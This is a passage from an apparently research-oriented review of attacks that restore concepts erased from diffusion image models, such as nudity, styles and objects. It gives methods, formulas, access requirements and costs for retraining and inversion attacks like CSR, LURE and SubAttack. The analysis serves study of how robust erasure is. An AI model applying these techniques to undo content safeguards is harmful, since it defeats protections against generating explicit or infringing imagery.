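Sun and colleagues make a more ambitious argument for LURE, their retraining attack from January 2026. They define a function F of the text, the weights θ and the latent z. F is near 0 when the picture matches the text, and erasure raises it. They use the implicit function theorem to argue that a suitable change in the weights brings F back to about 0.

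The theorem itself is about something narrower. Suppose z is the best latent for the current weights, so that F has zero slope with respect to z. Let H_z be the matrix of second derivatives with respect to z, and H_zθ the matrix of mixed second derivatives. If H_z is invertible, a small change δθ in the weights moves the best latent by approximately

δz = −H_z⁻¹ · H_zθ · δθ

This describes how the best latent shifts when the weights change. It gives no reason to expect F to fall to 0, and it holds only for small changes.

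Sun and colleagues' formula for the weight change requires the matrix of F's second derivatives with respect to the weights to be invertible. They derive this from an assumption that the network is smooth in its weights, but smoothness isn't enough. For example, x⁴ is smooth, but its second derivative is zero at its minimum. In a network with attention layers, the matrix is not invertible at any minimum. Each attention layer compares "queries" from the image with "keys" from the text. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every output unchanged, so F is flat in that direction.

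The conclusion is still true, but only trivially, because changing the weights back to the original ones restores the concept. A suitable change would also turn a blank network of the same design into the original model, so the existence of such a change is not evidence of what the erased model kept.

LURE's experiments have a similar weakness. The attacker takes three pictures of each erased concept and fine-tunes the U-Net for 1,000 steps, with four pictures per step. After UCE erased four objects at once, the attack raised the rate for golf balls from 0.2% to 100%, compared with 95.2% for the original model. This is a strong attack, but people also fine-tune models on a few photographs to make them generate things they were never trained on, such as the person's own dog.

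LURE supplies information beyond the three pictures. During sampling, a verifier that Sun and colleagues trained on real pictures accepts a result only if the target is the most probable concept. Joint fine-tuning without LURE's additions restored English springers in 9.6% of images and tench in 13.2%, while the full method reached 92.0% and 69.6%. Some of that gain may come from the verifier rejecting failures.

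The speed of relearning would be more informative than the final rate, which can't distinguish between models that both end near 100%. If an erased model needed 50 steps to generate golf balls again, and a model never trained on images of them needed 1,000, the erased model must have kept something useful.

### What the attacker brings

When an attack supplies more outside information, the erased model has less to contribute. The last column of the table gives predictions, not test results, for a competent image model that has never seen a golf ball.

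| Attack | Supplied from outside | What a model ignorant of golf balls might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Latent inversion | A picture of the ball, carried by the latent | Close to the same picture |
| Diffusion completion | The original model's early steps | A round white object, perhaps without dimples |
| Inpainting | Everything outside the mask | A continuation of the visible edges and texture |
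| ConceptAgent | A coloured silhouette, a description and a ranking of the results | A plausible ball, if the description is good |
| LURE | Three pictures, 1,000 training steps and a verifier | A golf ball it has just learned |
| Textual inversion | Reference pictures, reduced to one learned vector | An approximation made of familiar parts |
| Noise-based probe | CLIP's choice among 24 images | Almost never a golf ball |

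In ConceptAgent, a language model breaks the erased concept down into shape, colour, surroundings and fine details such as texture and material. The prompt for turning the silhouette into an object comes from those fine details. If the concept is a golf ball and the prompt mentions a dimpled white surface, the erased model must be able to generate dimples and white balls, but the language model has supplied the information about how a golf ball combines them.

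The evidence that a model kept a concept is strongest when little of the recovered image comes from outside the model and the sampler starts from fresh noise. For UCE and ESD, there is plenty of such evidence, from both learned words and added noise. For STEREO, most of the successful recoveries come from latent inversion and diffusion completion, which supply much of the image.

### The controls so far

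*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* compares pictures of the erased concept with COCO photographs, and the erased models with the original one.

Neither comparison includes a subject that the model hasn't learned. If inversion works on any natural photograph, it would give similar results for golf balls and COCO scenes whether or not the model had kept the concept of golf balls.

The scrambled church picture in the same paper comes closer, because the model is unlikely to have learned such pictures. Its latent had a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, roughly seven standard deviations above the average for random noise. The intact church's latent had a value of 23,050, about two standard deviations below that average. The likelihood therefore differed for this very unnatural picture, but a photograph of an unfamiliar object still has the smooth surfaces and consistent light of a natural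 photograph and might invert well.

The most revealing control is the untrained network that led Xiang and colleagues to add an energy penalty to TINA+. But even with the correct energy, recovery doesn't guarantee that the model kept the concept.

A simple thought experiment shows why. Imagine a network that ignores its input and always predicts the same fixed pattern of noise, n. Inverting any picture through it gives

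z(T) = √a(T) · picture + √(1 − a(T)) · n

Running the sampler forwards subtracts n again and returns the picture's latent exactly. Since z(T) is almost entirely ordinary noise, its length and likelihood are normal. This network would do very well on both measures in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* for any picture, without raising the energy penalty, even though it would produce only static from fresh noise.

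The full TINA+ attack would do worse on this network, because it starts the inversion from random noise that doesn't match n. No real erased model works this way, but the example shows that a good reconstruction from a latent of normal length is possible without any knowledge of what the picture contains.

### A model that never learned the concept

The missing comparison is a well-trained model whose training data contained no golf balls. The handwritten-digit experiment by Pham and colleagues came close to this for textual inversion. Repeating it with latent inversion, diffusion completion and ConceptAgent would help a great deal, because these attacks give the model much more information than textual inversion does.

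Researchers would train two models on the same data, except that one set has no golf balls, and then erase golf balls from the model that saw them. They would run each attack on the original, the erased and the never-trained model. With O, E and N for the three success rates, a rough measure of what the erased model kept is

retained share = (E − N) / (O − N)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 78% of pictures with the original model and 72% with the erased one. If the never-trained model reaches only 5%, the retained share is about 92%. If it reaches 70%, the retained share is 25%, but that figure is unreliable because, with 50 pictures per model, each rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. An attack that succeeds this often on all three models therefore can't measure retention.

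Training Stable Diffusion twice would be expensive, but a smaller model would be enough for a first test. Another option, which needs no model training, is to attack the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures of something that didn't exist when its developers trained it. The Phryge, the mascot of the 2024 Paris Olympics, would qualify because the organisers unveiled it a few months after that model's release. If TINA+ regenerated the Phryge as reliably as it regenerates tench, its results on tench would be poor evidence that the edited model kept the concept.

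Such a test wouldn't settle what "keeping a concept" should mean. Rusanovsky and colleagues count a model as remembering a concept if it can generate the concept with reasonable likelihood, whether that ability comes from training pictures or from generalisation. By that definition, a model remembers golf balls if it can assemble one from white spheres and dimples, even if its training pictures included no golf balls.

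Whether it matters that a model kept a concept depends on the reason for erasing it. An artist who wants her paintings out of a model has good reason to ask where a recovered style comes from, but a developer who wants the model never to draw a certain kind of picture cares only whether it can. If a model never trained on the concept can also be made to produce it, even retraining without the concept wouldn't solve the developer's problem.

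## What each kind of attack explains

An attack can make a model generate golf balls again after that concept has been erased, without explaining why the model can still draw them. Several papers describe their attacks as interpretable, but the term can refer to three different properties. An attack has a readable input if a person can understand what it gives the model. It has a traceable procedure if a person can follow the steps and inspect the result of each one. It gives an internal explanation if it identifies what inside the model responds to the attack and restores the concept. Many attacks have only one of these properties.

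### Readable inputs and traceable steps

Textual inversion is fairly simple, but the word it learns is a list of 768 numbers that a reader can't interpret. An inverted latent looks like static even when it encodes nearly the whole picture. Searches over real tokens produce prompts that are little easier to interpret, and Komaei Koma and colleagues describe them as gibberish that even simple rule-based filters could catch.

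The BEAP attack has a language model rewrite the prompt in ordinary sentences to get past filters, not to explain the model. Still, a readable prompt suggests a hypothesis, for example that a model with "golf ball" erased still responds to a description of a small dimpled ball. But the prompt may have worked because of a single word, or because it suited one particular starting noise. Testing this would require changing the words one at a time and running each version with many seeds.

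ConceptAgent, which starts the erased model from a coloured silhouette, is the easiest attack to follow. A person can look at the list of surrogates, the silhouettes, the cut-out ball and the finished scene, and can often see where a failed attack went wrong. Sun and colleagues also propose an internal mechanism, in which the surrogate and the erased concept pass through shared intermediate states. Their test, which switches between the original and the erased model, doesn't use silhouettes, so it can't confirm this.

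A direct test would record the erased model's activations as it turns a white disc into a golf ball, and compare them with the original model's activations as it generates one from a prompt. Starting from a white square or a green disc would also show whether shape and colour matter as the explanation requires.

### An embedding made of existing words

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, make the learned word itself readable. Their attack, SubAttack, runs textual inversion on the erased model with one restriction. The embedding v has to be a mixture of the embeddings e(i) that the text encoder already stores for its tokens:

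v = Σ α(i) · e(i), with α(i) = g(e(i)) ≥ 0

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small network g takes each token's embedding and returns a weight for that token, and training changes only g. The weights can't be negative because a mixture such as "more of this word, less of that one" is harder to interpret. After training, the tokens with the largest weights describe the embedding.

One embedding may miss other ways of reaching the concept, so SubAttack learns five. After each one, it removes that embedding's direction from every token in the vocabulary:

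new e(i) = e(i) − [v · e(i) / ‖v‖²] · v

Any mixture of the altered tokens is then at right angles to v, so the next round has to find a different direction.

#### What the words revealed

After ESD had erased garbage trucks from a model, plain prompts produced a garbage truck in only 4% of its images. The heavily weighted words for that model included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For churches, the words included "kirk", biblical names and activities that take place in a church. For Van Gogh's style, they included "oats" and "night".

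When Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on the original model, the words were mostly direct synonyms of the concept. For weakly erased models, they were a mixture of direct synonyms and indirect associations, and for strongly erased models, they were mostly indirect associations. This fits the idea that erasure stops a concept's name and closest synonyms from producing it, but not more distantly related words.

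They also measured the CLIP similarity between the learned embeddings and the erased concept. For Van Gogh, the similarity was lowest under ESD and Forget-Me-Not (0.61) and highest under UCE (0.74). The UCE model still produced the style in 71% of images without any attack, so this measure may mostly reflect failures that plain prompts already expose.

#### How well the attack worked

The main tests used 900 combinations of prompt and seed for each concept. The results for churches were as follows.

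| Attack | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | UCE | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 51.6% | 6.6% | 43.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.7% | 35.3% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Concept Inversion | 82.0% | 97.8% | 81.9% | 76.7% |
| SubAttack | 91.3% | 97.8% | 82.7% | 84.9% |

Averaged over churches, Van Gogh's style and nudity on these four kinds of model, SubAttack succeeded in 89% of cases, compared with 85% for Concept Inversion, 67% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 34% with no attack.

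SubAttack's four-point lead over Concept Inversion is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack, because Chen and colleagues counted a success if any of SubAttack's five embeddings worked, while Concept Inversion apparently had only one. SubAttack took 54 seconds per test case and Concept Inversion took 11, which is consistent with this difference. It is safer to conclude that building the embedding from existing words lowers the attack's success rate very little.

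#### How much the words explain

The word lists are less informative than they look. The text encoder has tens of thousands of tokens, but each embedding has only 768 numbers, so many different mixtures give exactly the same vector, and the mixture affects the diffusion model only through this vector. The network g is probably also biased towards lists of related words, since it will tend to give similar weights to words with similar embeddings. In one example, the largest weights were only 0.05 to 0.08, so no single word dominated. The list explains the attack only to the extent that an embedding rebuilt from the listed words alone would still work.

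The embeddings also transferred between models, so a list may reveal little about any one erasure. Church embeddings learned on the ESD model worked in 84% of cases on the UCE model and 92% on the SPM model, at least as often as embeddings learned directly on those models. Embeddings from the erased models also worked in over 80% of cases on the original model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the erased models inherited these associations from the original, which seems right.

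The defence SubDefense tests the explanation better. It removes the directions that SubAttack found from every token embedding. If the erased model could produce the concept only through those directions, removing them should stop other attacks as well.

On the UCE model with churches erased, removing 20 directions reduced SubAttack's success rate from 82.7% to 5.2%, even though the attack could learn new embeddings afterwards. UnlearnDiffAtk's rate fell much less, from 61.7% to 39.8%. For nudity under ESD, Concept Inversion's rate fell only from 85.1% to 75.7%, even though SubDefense removed 100 directions and filtered any newly learned embedding. Removing more directions reduced the rate to 8.9%, but image quality drops more sharply beyond 100 directions.

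SubAttack therefore finds directions that can produce the concept, and blocking them has a measurable effect, but it doesn't find all of them. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the directions are unique or that they hold the complete concept. The directions also belong to the text encoder's input, so they don't show which parts of the U-Net turn the embedding into a church.

### SAE-Audit: changing the model's activations

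*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-Audit, a method that finds features in the U-Net whose response to a concept became weaker after erasure, adds the missing response back during generation, and checks whether the concept returns. The method does not change the prompt or the weights, but it needs white-box access to both the original and the erased model.

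#### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each position in the half-finished image, a block of the U-Net produces a list of up to 1,280 numbers, called activations. A single number in this list rarely has a clear meaning, because networks spread information across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger learned dictionary. With h for the activations after rescaling,

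z = the 32 largest entries of ReLU(W_e · (h − b) + c), with all others set to zero

reconstruction = W_d · z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction. The dictionary has four times as many features as the block has activations, so a block with 1,280 activations gets 5,120 features. At most 32 of them are active at any position. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur.

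Shi and colleagues trained each SAE only on the original model's activations, then used it to encode activations from both models. This gives both models the same features, so each feature can be compared directly between them.

#### Finding the weakened features

The comparison uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same city pavement. For each feature, Shi and colleagues subtract its average value under the dog prompt from its value under the cat prompt. With m_old and m_new for the average difference in the original and the erased model,

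specificity A = |m_old| / (standard deviation of the difference in the original model)

persistence R = m_new / m_old, limited to the range from 0 to 1

score = A · (1 − R)

If a feature is higher by 2.0 for cats than for dogs in the original model but only by 0.2 in the erased one, R is 0.1 and the feature's score is 90% of its specificity. A feature that erasure left unchanged scores 0, however specific it is to cats.

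SAE-Audit works on three of the U-Net's 38 available blocks and takes the ten highest-scoring features in each. It has two settings for choosing the blocks. The "contrast" setting favours blocks where the original model's response to the concept is consistent across prompts and seeds, while "rel" favours blocks where the response is large relative to the block's ordinary activations.

#### Adding the response back

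During generation, SAE-Audit adds a fixed vector to the erased model's activations in each chosen block:

new activations = old activations + α · s · W_d · p

Here p contains m_old for the ten selected features and zero for the rest, s undoes the earlier rescaling, and α sets the strength. The vector is the same for every position, step and test prompt. Shi and colleagues chose α on one set of scenes and tested on another. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

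#### Results on 67 cases

The tests covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, including ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED and MACE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 gave enough images in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model didn't. Most of the other 11 had barely erased the concept, and SPEED accounted for seven of them.

A case counted as recovered if the method's success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the random control's and a paired statistical test also favoured the method. SAE-Audit recovered 22 of 67 cases with the contrast setting, 37 with the rel setting, and 40 with at least one of the two.

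| Type of concept | Cases | Recovered with either setting |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

With the better setting, cats returned in 62% to 81% of images under five erasure methods and in 10% under ESD-u. Monet's style never returned.

The count of 40 is optimistic because it uses the better of two results on the same test scenes. Test results also influenced some design choices, and Shi and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory.

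The detectors made some recoveries look better than they were. With the rel setting, bicycles returned in every image under all five methods tested, but repeated bicycle frames filled the images. The prompts also included a person, but a detector found one in only 1% of these images, down from at least 99% before the injection.

All five recovered styles were versions of Georges Seurat's, whose paintings consist of small dots. Adding the option "a pointillist painting" to the classifier cut the rate for Seurat from 94% to 19% under ESD-x and from 78% to 22% under UCE. Most of the original model's Seurat images kept their label, so SAE-Audit had evidently restored the dots more than the rest of Seurat's style.

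Recovery also seems to depend on which part of the model the erasure edited. SAE-Audit recovered the concept in 35 of 54 cases where only cross-attention was edited, but in only 5 of 13 under ESD-u, which edits everything except cross-attention. A likely reason is that a cross-attention edit leaves intact most of the layers that turn these activations into a picture.

### Comparing SAE-Audit with other attacks

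#### Methods with similar access

Shi and colleagues compared SAE-Audit with other methods that leave the erased model's weights unchanged, receive no picture of the concept and generate one image per test. The results are averages over the 67 cases with the rel setting.

| Method | Success rate | Cases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit | 40% | 38 |
| Features chosen as in SAeUron | 35% | 33 |
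| Features with the largest difference | 22% | 20 |
| Average difference in activations, without an SAE | 20% | 23 |
| Another concept's direction | 4% | 5 |
| Random features | 2% | – |
| Noise-based probe, one image | 4% | 1 |

The count is 38 here, not 37 as before, because the 20-point margin is measured against the average of 16 random controls instead of a single control, and one more case meets it. SAeUron is an erasure method that suppresses a concept's SAE features, and the researchers reversed it to add those features.

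The random features received a push of the same size, so the gap between 40% and 2% is good evidence that the choice of features matters. For styles, though, the plain average difference did better than SAE-Audit (37% against 24%). It brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, but usually not the composition.

The noise-based probe is at a disadvantage in this comparison because only SAE-Audit receives a direction computed from the original model. The researchers still describe the two methods as having the same access, because neither uses a target image.

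#### Attacks with more access

The appendix compares SAE-Audit with attacks that have more access or more attempts. In the contrast setting used for this comparison, SAE-Audit averaged only 21%. The noise-based probe reached 39% when it kept the best of 24 sampler settings. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 42% with a target picture and about 400 gradient computations for each image. Concept Inversion reached 66% after learning a word from 25 pictures, and beat SAE-Audit in 58 of the 67 cases.

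The probe's rise from 4% to 39% shows how much the number of attempts can matter, although some of the 24 settings may also work better than the default. Under ESD-x, Concept Inversion restored Van Gogh's style in every test image, while SAE-Audit restored it in 12% at best. An erased model may therefore still be able to draw a concept that SAE-Audit fails to recover.

A further test helps explain some of these failures. In five cases, using the contrast setting, Shi and colleagues replaced the erased model's activations in the three chosen blocks with the original model's at every step. Cats returned in 89% of images under ESD-x and 92% under UCE, but Van Gogh's style didn't return at all under ESD-x. SAE-Audit also recovered the cats but not the style. Better features in the same three blocks would probably not have helped with Van Gogh, because even the original model's complete activations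 there weren't enough.

Of these attacks, this one comes closest to an internal explanation. Restoring the activations at certain places in the network is enough to bring back a cat, but the same approach fails for a style.

### Whether the selected features are the right ones

SAE-Audit also claims, more specifically, that recovery depends on the features that erasure weakened. Shi and colleagues tested this by injecting features whose response had survived erasure, ranked by A · R. These did very little. With the contrast setting, they averaged 4%, compared with 22% for the weakened features and 2% for the random control.

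A smaller test on 48 images compared ways of choosing features for cats under UCE. All the methods used the same blocks, SAEs and push size.

| How the features were ranked | Images with a cat |
|---|---|
| Specificity × weakening, A · (1 − R) | 8 |
| Specificity alone, A | 1 |
| Specificity × persistence, A · R | 0 |
| Size of the average difference | 2 |
| SAeUron's score | 21 |

Taking the weakening into account raised the count from 1 to 8. But SAeUron's score did far better, and it compares a feature's activity on the concept with its activity on everything else, not its activity before and after erasure. So the features that erasure weakened most are not necessarily the ones that best restore the concept. The test covered only one concept and one erasure method, so it doesn't show which approach is better in general.

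The selected features also depend on how the researchers measure the weakening. In the main method, each model follows its own path from noise to image, so the two models soon have different latents. When both models received identical latents in the cat and UCE case, the weakening remained, but only 8 of the top 30 features were the same. Some features in the original list may have changed because the picture had changed, rather than because erasure had altered the model's response to cats.

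SAE-Audit's features aren't readable like SubAttack's words, because each is a numbered entry in one particular SAE, and training another SAE would give a different numbering. SubAttack's words describe the input and reveal little about the network. SAE-Audit tests what happens inside the network, though its description of that is limited.

The timing of the injection is more informative. In 72 tests, adding the vector throughout generation gave an average success rate of 24%, compared with 19% for the first half only and 9% for the second half only. This supports Sun and colleagues' view that the early steps matter most for a picture's content. Seurat was again an exception, since adding the dots late usually worked better.

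### The fresh test and the human ratings

Because the main results were exploratory, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the case in which UCE erased cats, using public weights. They fixed every setting before generating images of six new kinds of scene. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the injection and in none of the 48 with random features.

This confirms that the injection has an effect, but a much smaller one than before. The success rate was 7 of 48, or about 15%, compared with 76% for the same case in the main results. That is too low to count as a recovery under the study's own rule. Part of the drop comes from harder images. The main results excluded scenes in which the original model failed to draw a clear cat, while the fresh test kept them all, and the original model passed in only 21 of 48. But even 7 of 21 would be a success rate of only a third, well below 76%.

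Human raters were more favourable. For this case, three raters judged 20 images from each of four conditions. The last column counts the images in which at least two raters each found a recognisable cat, the right setting and the right arrangement of the scene.

| Condition | Recognisable cat | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Erased model | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
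| Erased model, random features | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Erased model, SAE-Audit | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The raters judged the settings correct equally often with SAE-Audit and with random features, so bringing back the cat didn't noticeably damage the scene. They recognised cats at a higher rate than the detector's 7 of 48. Their sample may have been easier, or the detector may have missed cats that people could see.

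A pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, gave a much weaker result. After English springers were erased, the classifier detected the breed in 11 of 48 images with the injection, 8 with random features and 6 with neither.

### What the injected direction supplies

Shi and colleagues warn that the injected direction and the SAE both carry information about the concept from the original model. SAE-Audit shows that the erased model responds to this information, but not how much information about the concept the erased model itself retained.

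The cat direction can introduce a cat that the prompt didn't ask for, especially when the prompt asks for a similar animal. One test used an earlier version of the method to add the cat direction to an ESD-x model prompted for dogs. A detector found a cat in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 with random features, and only 20 of the images made with the cat direction still showed a dog. On truck prompts, cats appeared in 5 of 40 images.

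The SAE has an effect even without the direction. Another version of the method replaced a UCE model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions of them. This alone restored cats in 16% to 34% of images, probably because the SAEs had learned to reconstruct only the original model's activations. SAE-Audit avoids most of this effect by adding back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so only the chosen direction changes the activations.

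The direction is identical at every position in the image, though, so it can't specify where the ears, eyes and legs should go. When a complete cat appears in a sensible pose, that arrangement must have come from the erased model. The model may have used information it retained about cats, or information about dogs and other four-legged animals.

Some failed images contained features of the object without their arrangement. In a few, cat fur filled the frame, or a single eye and a nose appeared at the edge. Truck directions sometimes produced box-shaped buildings or piles of wheels.

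## What black-box and white-box access each allow

Very few attacks on erased models would work through an ordinary text box, even among those researchers call black-box. Someone with the model's weights can run almost all of them, and can also retrain the model until it can again generate an erased concept, such as golf balls. Two studies concentrate on retraining. *Erased or Dormant* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) retrains models erased with ESD and UCE. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the retraining method CSR to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, a newer transformer model.

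The table lists the main attacks, roughly from the least access to the most. The costs are those of the published experiments.

| Attack | Access to the erased model | What the attacker supplies | What the attack optimises | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAP | Text prompts | A language model, detectors, a text encoder | The prompt | Up to 100 images per starting prompt |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text prompts | A text encoder, paired sentences | The prompt's tokens | No images during the search |
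| Concept arithmetic | Prompts with plus and minus signs | Detour prompts | Nothing | One image per attempt |
| ConceptAgent | A starting image | A language model that reads images, a segmentation program | Nothing | About 500 runs for 300 candidates |
| Word learned on a stand-in | A way to insert an embedding | A stand-in model, a reference picture | An embedding | 1,500 steps per picture |
| Diffusion completion | A way to insert a latent | The original model | Nothing | One image per attempt |
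| Noise-based probe | The sampling loop | CLIP, to choose an image | Nothing | 24 images per prompt |
| Textual inversion on the erased model | Weights | Reference pictures | An embedding | 1,500 to 3,000 steps in two benchmarks |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights | A target picture | The prompt's tokens | About 400 gradient computations per image |
| TINA | Weights | A picture of the concept | A latent | 1,250 steps per picture |
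| SAE-Audit | Weights and activations | The original model, trained SAEs | The SAEs, before the attack | SAE training, then one image per test |
| DreamBooth attack | Weights | Pictures of the concept | The weights | 500 steps, about 4 minutes |
| Reversed ESD | Weights | Probably the original model | The weights | About 200 steps, 6 minutes |
| CSR | Weights | The original model | The weights | 500 steps, 2.4 minutes (Stable Diffusion); 200 steps, 5 minutes (FLUX) |
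| LURE | Weights | Three pictures, a verifier | The weights | 1,000 steps |

### Attacks that need only a text box

Only BEAP and Ring-A-Bell would run against a service that accepts text and returns pictures. BEAP needs many pictures, though. Komaei Koma and colleagues assume that the service allows up to 100 per starting prompt, and their threat model excludes services that allow far fewer, delay the results or return no image. They tested BEAP on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the safety filters switched off, so the results show how erased models respond to these prompts. A commercial service might block some of the prompts or pictures.

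Tae and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell's prompt search on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which FLUX only partly shares, and tried the prompts on both models. The prompts raised the nudity rate more on FLUX. Averaged over six erasure methods, the rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4% on FLUX and from 8.6% to 13.0% on Stable Diffusion. Tae and colleagues attribute weaker results on FLUX to the difference in encoders, but these figures contradict that explanation, and a partly different encoder evidently gives little protection.

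Other attacks labelled black-box need inputs that a text box doesn't accept. Using the transferred words and latents of Weng and colleagues requires access to the pipeline behind the prompt, and ConceptAgent requires a starting image. Concept arithmetic comes closest to needing only a text box, since some services accept several prompts with positive and negative weights.

White-box token searches can also threaten a text-only service indirectly. If a company hosts an erased model that it also offers for download, an attacker can run UnlearnDiffAtk on the downloaded copy and type the resulting prompt into the service. The prompt may work less well there because the service sets its own starting noise.

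A test on a hosted service would be hard to interpret unless the company explained how it suppresses concepts. When the service fails to draw a golf ball, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is erasure, a prompt filter, a check on the finished picture or a gap in the training data. A successful attack would show that the service as a whole is vulnerable, but not which safeguard had failed.

### Retraining an erased model

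An attacker who has the weights can still use any of the black-box attacks, and can run BEAP on their own copy of the model as often as they like. They can also use gradients or retrain the model. One round of retraining makes recovery permanent, so that ordinary prompts produce the erased concept again.

#### ESD in reverse

Liu and Zhang's first attack reverses ESD's training, so that it moves the model towards the erased concept. With c for the erased concept and c* for a broader one, such as "a photo of a building" for a church, the target is

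target = ε(z, t, c*) + γ · [ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)]

where γ sets the strength. The paper is unclear about which model supplies these predictions. In a model erased with ESD, the bracket points away from the concept, because that is what ESD trained it to do. Adding it would erase the concept further. The predictions therefore almost certainly come from the original model.

The second attack uses DreamBooth, a standard way of teaching a model a user's own object. It retrains the model on a few pictures of the erased concept, labelled with a rare new word, and on pictures of a broader class so that the model can still generate other things.

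The table gives the share of images in which a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the object. The original model's rate was 93.3% for golf balls and averaged 74.9% over ten objects.

| Erased model | Before the attack | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, golf ball | 0.0% | 95.3% | 33.8% |
| ESD, ten objects | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE, golf ball | 68.5% | 90.5% | 15.0% |
| UCE, ten objects | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

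Reversed ESD restored the ESD models to roughly the original model's level on almost every object. It did much worse on UCE models, recovering tench in only 4.5% of images. Liu and Zhang suggest this is because UCE changes the concept so little, which seems backwards, since a smaller change should be easier to undo. Two hundred steps may have been too few. Measuring recovery every 50 steps would show whether the rate was still rising. They report an average of 59.0% for this attack on UCE, but the ten figures in their table average 48.8%.

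The DreamBooth attack lowered the rate of golf balls in the UCE model's images from 68.5% to 15.0%. UCE had barely erased golf balls to begin with, and retraining the model on a few pictures may have damaged what it could already draw. A low rate after DreamBooth is therefore poor evidence that an erasure worked.

The style results need more caution. Liu and Zhang report a CLIP score of 0.97 for Caravaggio's style on the ESD model after DreamBooth, compared with 0.23 for the original model. CLIP scores between an image and a text are rarely this high, so these figures may compare images with other images, or may contain an error.

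Reversed ESD took 369 seconds and DreamBooth took 245 seconds on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming.

#### Concept Score Relearning

CSR is even closer to ESD. The original model first generates 40 pictures of the concept. Each training step adds noise to the latent of one of these pictures and moves the erased model's prediction for the concept's name towards

target = ε_old(z, t, ∅) + η · [ε_old(z, t, c) − ε_old(z, t, ∅)]

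This is ESD's target with the minus sign changed to a plus. On FLUX, the same formula uses velocities instead of noise. CSR updates the whole U-Net in Stable Diffusion but only 21% of the transformer in FLUX, all in the attention layers.

The pictures matter even though they never serve as targets. When Tae and colleagues replaced them with unrelated ones, CSR's success rate on nudity in the ESD models fell from 33.0% to 10.5% on Stable Diffusion and from 38.3% to 2.8% on FLUX. The training apparently has to use latents that resemble the concept.

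CSR raised the average nudity rate across six erasure methods from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX. But the original FLUX model produced nudity in only 19.7% of images on the same test, so CSR made nudity more than twice as common as it was before erasure. A likely reason is the setting η = 3. With η = 1, the erased model learns to match the original, while a larger value exaggerates the difference that the concept's name makes, as guidance does. The FLUX result therefore combines recovery with amplification. Training the original model towards the same target would show how much amplification contributes.

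Other kinds of concept also returned. One test counted a concept as present if CLIP picked it from ten options with at least 90% confidence. By this measure, the rate for entity concepts rose from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion erased with ESD, and from 10% to 51% on FLUX. Van Gogh's style returned in only 12% to 36% of FLUX images, depending on the erasure method. The classifier may partly explain this low rate, because it never ranked Van Gogh first even for the unerased FLUX model.

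CSR had the highest success rate in all 24 comparisons on nudity and violence, but some of the other attacks performed suspiciously badly, which makes them weak baselines. On the Stable Diffusion model erased with Ablating Concepts, plain prompts produced nudity in 10.5% of images, while UnlearnDiffAtk and Prompting4Debugging produced none. Human raters also saw less difference between attacks than the automatic judges did. Twenty people scored recovery of non-sexual concepts on a five-point scale, and CSR averaged 4.62, compared with 4.52 for ReFLUX, an earlier retraining attack designed for FLUX.

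By rough estimate, CSR also takes less than half the compute of a failed BEAP search, and afterwards it works for every prompt. A failed BEAP search uses all 100 images, which takes about 10,000 runs of the U-Net, assuming 50 denoising steps per image with two predictions each. CSR on Stable Diffusion takes about 2,000 runs to make its 40 pictures, and its 500 training steps add the equivalent of roughly 2,500 more if each step uses one latent.

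#### When the original model is not public

Like diffusion completion, CSR needs the original model, which can already generate golf balls, so CSR is no use to someone who only wants pictures of them. As with LURE, high success after CSR retraining is poor evidence that the erased model kept the concept, because the original model supplies the correct output at every step.

If a company erases a concept before releasing a model and never publishes the original, CSR and diffusion completion cannot be used, at least in their published forms, because they require the original model. DreamBooth, LURE and textual inversion still work, because they need only the released weights and some pictures of the concept. Keeping the original private therefore gives some protection against recovering a concept that is hard to find pictures of, but very little when pictures are easy to find, as with golf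 balls.

### What open release gives away

Weng and colleagues call white-box access "rarely realistic", which is fair for a hosted service. But they tested edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model whose weights anyone can download, which gives every user white-box access.

A downloaded model includes all of the network's weights, and the software that runs it can usually compute gradients. The developer can't limit how many attempts an attacker makes, see which ones succeed, or withdraw copies people already have. A licence may forbid retraining but can't prevent it.

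Erasure can still be useful in an open model because it prevents accidental generation and hinders users who won't make the effort to undo it. But it shouldn't count as a barrier to a determined user when retraining takes a few minutes.

Some services provide part of this access without releasing any weights. Customers who can personalise a model with uploaded photographs may be able to do something very close to the DreamBooth attack. The service could check the uploads for the erased concept, but it can't do this when the training runs on someone else's computer.

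### Finding out which concept was erased

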